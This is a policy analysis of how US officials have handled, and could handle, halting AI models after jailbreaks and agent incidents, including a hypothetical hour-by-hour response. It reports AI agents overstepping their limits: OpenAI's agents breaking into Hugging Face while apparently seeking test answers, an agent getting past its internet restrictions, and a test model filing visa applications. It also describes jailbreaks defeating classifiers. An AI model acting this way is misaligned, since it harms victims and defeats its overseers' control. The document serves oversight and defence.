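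Outsiders can't tell how well this works. A government report on 2023 gives the number of flaws that agencies disclosed, 39, but not the number they kept secret. Keeping a flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw for about five years before someone stole its tool for exploiting it. The tool was published in 2017 and made the NotPetya attack far more destructive.

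A jailbreak might not go through this process. Like the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the rules concern threats to computer systems and their data, so they probably don't cover a prompt that only gets dangerous advice from a chatbot. An agency that found such a prompt could probably keep it secret without asking the board. The White House could change this by adding jailbreaks to the rules.

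### When nobody can finish the repair

Coordinated disclosure works because a repair eventually makes the details much less dangerous, but jailbreaks can rarely be repaired that fully. If Anthropic's new classifier for Fable blocked 99 per cent of attempts, slightly fewer than the company claims, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic can suspend the accounts of people who keep trying, but it can't say the problem is fixed, as a software company can after repairing a bug.

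A 90-day deadline makes little sense for such a flaw, especially if the technique also works on rival models whose developers need different amounts of time to fix it. With an open-weight model, existing copies could still be unprotected when the deadline passes. But if nothing were disclosed, businesses running those copies would not know they need extra filters.

A better rule would be to publish the kind of failure, the models it affects, and how often attacks succeed before and after the fix, while independent testers keep the exact prompts private. Attackers would learn that a weakness exists and might search for it. But without published results, customers would have only the developer's word that its safeguards work, and developers would have less reason to improve them.

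### The June letter and the August reports

The public first heard about the June order from Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that an American official had confirmed only that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The department did not answer Reuters' questions about its legal powers. Lawyers could not compare the order with those powers until Bloomberg published the order's text on 16 June.

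The text did not give readers enough information to check the danger. Lutnick named a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models but gave no evidence for it, and the Harvard Law Review noted that he did not explain which uses he had in mind. In his letter of 26 June, which Axios also obtained, he wrote that Anthropic now had appropriate safeguards and had committed to work on "protocols and standards", but he described neither. S&P Global (2026) reported that the public learned only in July, when an official told a House committee, that other agencies had not conducted a review.

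This secrecy probably hurt the government too. Just Security observed that some people suspected officials of singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. It suggested that the department end the speculation by explaining the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Officials could have done this without publishing the jailbreak.

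OpenAI disclosed much more about the Hugging Face incident. Its August report is 37 pages long, and the review by METR and Redwood Research is 91. Outsiders could also compare these with Hugging Face's account, and all three give 13 July as the date the attack ended. But the victim's records had limits. Fortune (2026), covering Hugging Face's findings in July, described the agents as looking for test answers. METR could read the agents' written reasoning, which suggested a different motive.

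OpenAI first supplied METR with about 285 transcripts that it had selected itself. Because METR complained about the gaps, OpenAI shared a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. From the extra visit, the reviewers also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent.

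OpenAI still controlled important parts of the review. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. This worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

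| What outsiders wanted to check | June order | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes; Anthropic announced it and an official confirmed the letter | Yes; the attacker's developer and the victim both published accounts |
| Whom did it affect? | Largely; customers knew they had lost access | Partly; OpenAI left some affected services unnamed |
| Why did those in charge act as they did? | Only the legal basis, after the press obtained the letter | Only from OpenAI's account; METR did not examine the company's response |
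| Is the technical explanation right? | Hardly; officials published no tests, and Anthropic published only its own | Largely; METR read the agents' reasoning but could not rerun the main model |

Forlini noted that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. The instructions would help show whether the test itself encouraged cheating, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use them.

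METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. GovAI proposes making independent investigations compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents. This would largely remove METR's worry that it might not be invited back, although the law would also have to specify who decides on redactions. Government orders need a similar check. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who can see classified evidence, could review an order like the one issued in June and publish a summary that omits the jailbreak.

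## How have officials weighed these considerations?

As far as the public knows, the US government has forced a developer to halt a model only once, when it used export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. Officials have handled later incidents with requests, inquiries and warnings. In the autumn President Trump set up a task force on AI, but it has no known power to stop a model.

### Who decides in Washington?

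On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order that mostly changes the government's name for AI. The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and requests a proposed legal definition within 60 days. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that existing statutes and regulations are unchanged. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media five days after signing the order. ExecutiveGov reports that the order directed the Force's creation, but the text contains no such instruction.

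Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

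The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report. Stan counts from that date, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. The report will cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The charter also reportedly proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to report incidents. The President's science advisers will write a separate report on AI risk that includes "model control and accountability".

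Clayton says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But no published document lets the Force order a model stopped, so Clayton would have to persuade an official with a suitable power to use it.

| Who | Can they stop a model? |
|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | No; it coordinates and recommends |
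| Justice Department task force | Not by itself; prosecutors can ask a judge for a warrant |
| Commerce Secretary | By restricting exports, though lawyers dispute whether this covers hosted models |
| FTC | By asking a judge to stop an unfair or deceptive practice |
| Defense Secretary | Only in military work, by excluding the product |
| CISA | Only in civilian federal agencies |
| President | Perhaps, with emergency powers that mostly need a foreign threat or a war |

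The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October. National Law Review (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. On request, prosecutors should notify the task force when they seek to open an investigation and before they bring charges. National Law Review expects this to slow investigations, although prosecutors do not appear to need the task force's approval. ExecutiveGov reports that they can skip the notice if public safety is under imminent threat or evidence could be lost. That exception would probably cover most incidents serious enough to justify a halt.

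The new task force also absorbed one that the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws. If California adopts the shutdown power its agencies have proposed, the same officials who coordinate AI prosecutions could sue the state over it.

### What the companies promised

On the day of the executive order, the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds executives from Amazon and Microsoft, but most accounts name only these six. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent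 directors oversee everything. By 4 December they had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and the committees were due to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

None of these promises requires a company to stop a model. Directors who learned that the controls had failed could tell managers to switch it off, but they could do that without the accord. The auditor reports to the board, so officials might not hear about a danger until the company told them. Kupor has suggested that officials should still be able to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

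Trump calls the accord "morally binding". It could also have a modest legal effect, because the FTC might accuse a company of deception for advertising audits it never carried out. Such a case would be far too slow to stop an attack. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, which relays a Reuters report.

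### One forced halt and several requests

In June, officials forced a halt over a jailbreak, although no one has publicly shown that it led to an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and caused damage, but officials did not order OpenAI to stop anything. The White House monitored the situation. The FTC and the European Commission later sought information, and California eventually sued. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September, according to Axios.

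OpenAI stopped some of its work itself. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in another training run got past its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 19 November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

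Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. A company can arrange such pauses faster and more precisely than a government could, but it also decides when the danger is over and has a commercial reason to decide quickly.

Officials also responded mildly when Anthropic disclosed its test model's visa applications in October. Clayton says they immediately told the company to help the affected bodies, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. They are not known to have ordered a halt in this case or any other made public. Between July and October, four developers disclosed about 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, and the TechRadar article counts more than 80.

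The government changed its approach again on 2 December, using a vague public warning to gain time for repairs, whereas in June it had tried to keep a capability away from foreigners. The National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the vulnerable systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They had assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But they expected criminals and hostile states to gain the same capabilities, and urged everyone to upgrade faster.

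### Why did officials halt Anthropic's models and not OpenAI's?

The law explains only part of the difference. Foreigners were using Anthropic's models, so export controls suited them, whereas the OpenAI model that did most of the hacking had no customers. But the Commerce Department could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from accessing that model's weights. That restriction would not have stopped the attack, since the agents were acting without any foreign user's help.

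The strength of the evidence explains even less. In July the victim and the developer both confirmed a serious intrusion, whereas in June the developer disputed that there was any new danger. If officials had been responding only to proven harm, they would have been tougher on OpenAI.

Public sale matters somewhat more, but the decisions fit better with whether outsiders could reach the model. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, so attackers could have used the jailbreak the same day. But officials also stopped Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the July attack, was a commercial product.

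There are good reasons to suspect that politics influenced officials' decisions. A federal judge later found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Trump has also made clear that he ranks outpacing China and protecting the economic gains from AI above the public's worries, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). That preference helps explain why officials left OpenAI alone, but it makes the June order harder to explain. Hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain their decisions either, since they treated the company more mildly in October and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

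The most convincing explanation is that officials considered both whether the developer was cooperating and whether the danger was continuing. OpenAI had already ended the runs when it told the public about its agents on 21 July, so a halt would have achieved little. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself. In June, by contrast, officials believed that a dangerous weakness was still available to customers and that the developer would not fix it. Anthropic disputes that account, and 90 minutes is very little time to cooperate. A handful of cases cannot confirm this explanation, particularly because the administration changed its approach to AI between June and October.

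### What have exercises tested?

Few officials have practised these decisions, and most published exercises cover only part of the problem. CISA ran two in 2024. The first, in June, involved more than 50 specialists from government and industry. The second, in September, had about 150 participants and dealt with an attack on AI in financial services. Both contributed to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about an incident. The playbook is useful for deciding whom to warn but does not cover when officials should halt a model.

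RAND, an American research institute, has studied more extreme cases. In its Robot Insurgency exercise, players act as the President's senior national-security advisers after cyberattacks on vital infrastructure have killed people. At first they do not know whether the attacker is a foreign government, a criminal group or AI agents outside anyone's control. They have to choose how to contain the damage, whom to blame and whether to work with other countries. RAND found that their choices depended heavily on whom they held responsible, which is plausible because retaliating against another state makes no sense if its computers are also under attack. But the designers built the uncertainty into the scenario, and players may act more boldly than officials would because they face no real deaths or lawsuits.

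RAND Europe's policy study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends agreeing before an emergency on warning signs, who must tell whom, and tested ways to contain a model. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers three options for stopping an AI that has already spread around the world: shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI systems to hunt it. Vermeer finds serious problems with all three. His paper is a good argument for acting while a developer can still switch the model off, but it gives little guidance on a jailbreak like the one in June.

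Repeated games can show more than a single session. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead countries and companies competing to build advanced AI. It describes races that become destabilising and companies whose interests conflict with those of their governments. However, the findings rest on the facilitators' observations, and the players decide strategy over years rather than what to do in the next six hours. None of these exercises is strong evidence of how Clayton or Lutnick would respond to a real attack.

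### What should count for or against a halt?

No agency has published a list of factors or said how much weight each should get. The cases and exercises suggest six.

| Factor | Favours a halt | Favours waiting or a smaller step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | People may die or lose vital services | The likely damage is small | The visa applications caused little known harm |
| Immediacy | The attack is continuing | The activity has ended | OpenAI had stopped its runs before it went public |
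| Confidence in the cause | Victim's and developer's records agree | Another model or a person may be responsible | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Reversibility | Officials can undo the halt but not the harm | The halt itself would do lasting damage | Customers got Fable back after 18 days |
| Developer's control | It cannot or will not contain the model | It has already contained it | Officials said Anthropic refused to act in June |
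| Narrower alternatives | None would work in time | Blocking accounts or one function would work | The second June letter exempted approved organisations |

A developer's assurance that it has contained a model deserves some scepticism. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted its tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends shutting down undesired activity, then verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. Officials could reasonably ask a developer for the results of that verification before deciding against a halt.

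### A hypothetical attack, hour by hour

In this invented case, Larch, an American developer, sells a hosted model to two million people and to 40 hospitals, which use it to schedule operations. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, a water company in Ohio tells CISA that an AI agent has got into its office computers and is looking for a way to control its pumps. The traffic seems to come from Larch's model.

**Hour 0.** The possible harm is severe, but officials know of only one victim and are not sure of the cause. They phone Larch with the internet addresses involved and ask it to suspend the accounts behind them. A wider halt would be premature, because Larch can suspend accounts within minutes. CISA sends the same addresses to other water companies and asks rival developers to check whether their own agents have used them. Officials say nothing publicly, because the attackers may not know anyone has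 noticed, but they agree to reconsider in six hours.

**Hour 6.** Larch confirms that its model is responsible. Attackers are using a new jailbreak and opening accounts faster than Larch can close them. Three more water companies have found intruders, and one is running a pumping station by hand. Officials ask Larch to stop the model from connecting to outside computers. Larch agrees for individual users but refuses for businesses, which pay the most for this function. Restricting individual users is not enough, because the attackers have started using stolen business accounts.

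The FTC therefore asks a judge for a temporary order against this one function, exempting the hospitals, whose connections Larch can monitor separately. The Commerce Department could send an export-control letter sooner, but the letter would cover only foreigners, and the attackers may be American. Suppose the judge hears from Larch by video and signs the order that evening. Larch gives its rivals a general description of the jailbreak and sends the exact prompts to the government's testers at CAISI. Because customers are about to lose a function, officials announce the restriction and the attacks on water companies, but they keep the prompts secret.

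**Hour 24.** There have been no new intrusions since Larch disabled the function, so officials are more confident about the cause and leave the rest of the model running. If the attacks had continued, officials should have suspected that someone had stolen the weights or was using another model, and shutting down Larch's whole service might have achieved very little. CAISSI finds that the jailbreak also works on one rival's model and privately tells that company, which disables the same function. Officials warn allied governments and publish the number of victims, the legal basis for the order and the time of the next review.

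By hour 72, Larch has built a filter that stops 98 of CAISSI's 100 attempts. Because persistent attackers could still get through, Larch also limits new accounts and has staff review suspicious connections. Officials support restoring the function to verified businesses first and to everyone else a day later if nothing goes wrong. Larch shares the filter's design with its rivals, and CISA tells the water companies to look for anything the agents left behind. The public gets a description of the failure, the test results and a date for the full report, but not the prompts.

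Small changes to the facts would justify a much harsher decision. If Larch could not disable the function separately and the agents had begun changing the chemicals in drinking water, officials should seek a full halt at hour 6, even though the hospitals would have to schedule operations by hand. If Larch had agreed to everything at hour 6, officials would not have needed to go to court.

### Does Washington need a playbook?

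Critics say the government is improvising. The day after the June order, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) called it further evidence that everyone involved needed a more stable regulatory system. The Cato Institute makes a similar complaint about the autumn agreements, which name no agency to judge whether companies have kept their promises and set no threshold for deciding that they haven't. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Super Intelligence Force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

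Vance argued on 29 September that the administration prefers to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did in finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. He also told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International). Kupor argues that product-liability law already makes developers responsible, and that there is "no magical kill switch" because American restraint would not stop rival countries.

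Flexibility is sensible for technical questions. A 2024 rule about model size, for example, would probably have missed a jailbreak that mattered only because of one function. Kupor's argument about rivals is also reasonable against proposals to slow AI development for years, but it has little bearing on switching off one function for three days while people use it to attack water companies.

The critics are right about procedure. Officials can decide in advance who may order a halt, what evidence that person must put in writing, how soon the order expires and who hears an appeal, even without predicting the next model. CISA and NIST have already published advice on sharing information and containing agents, but Washington still lacks a playbook for its own decisions. Clayton's task force could write a first version without new legislation, because it includes or works with most of the officials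 whose powers would be involved.

Only Congress could make such a procedure binding on future presidents. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of very large majorities for mandatory incident reporting and kill switches after November's elections, though he says support for some other measures is clearer. Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto a bill. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted for it.
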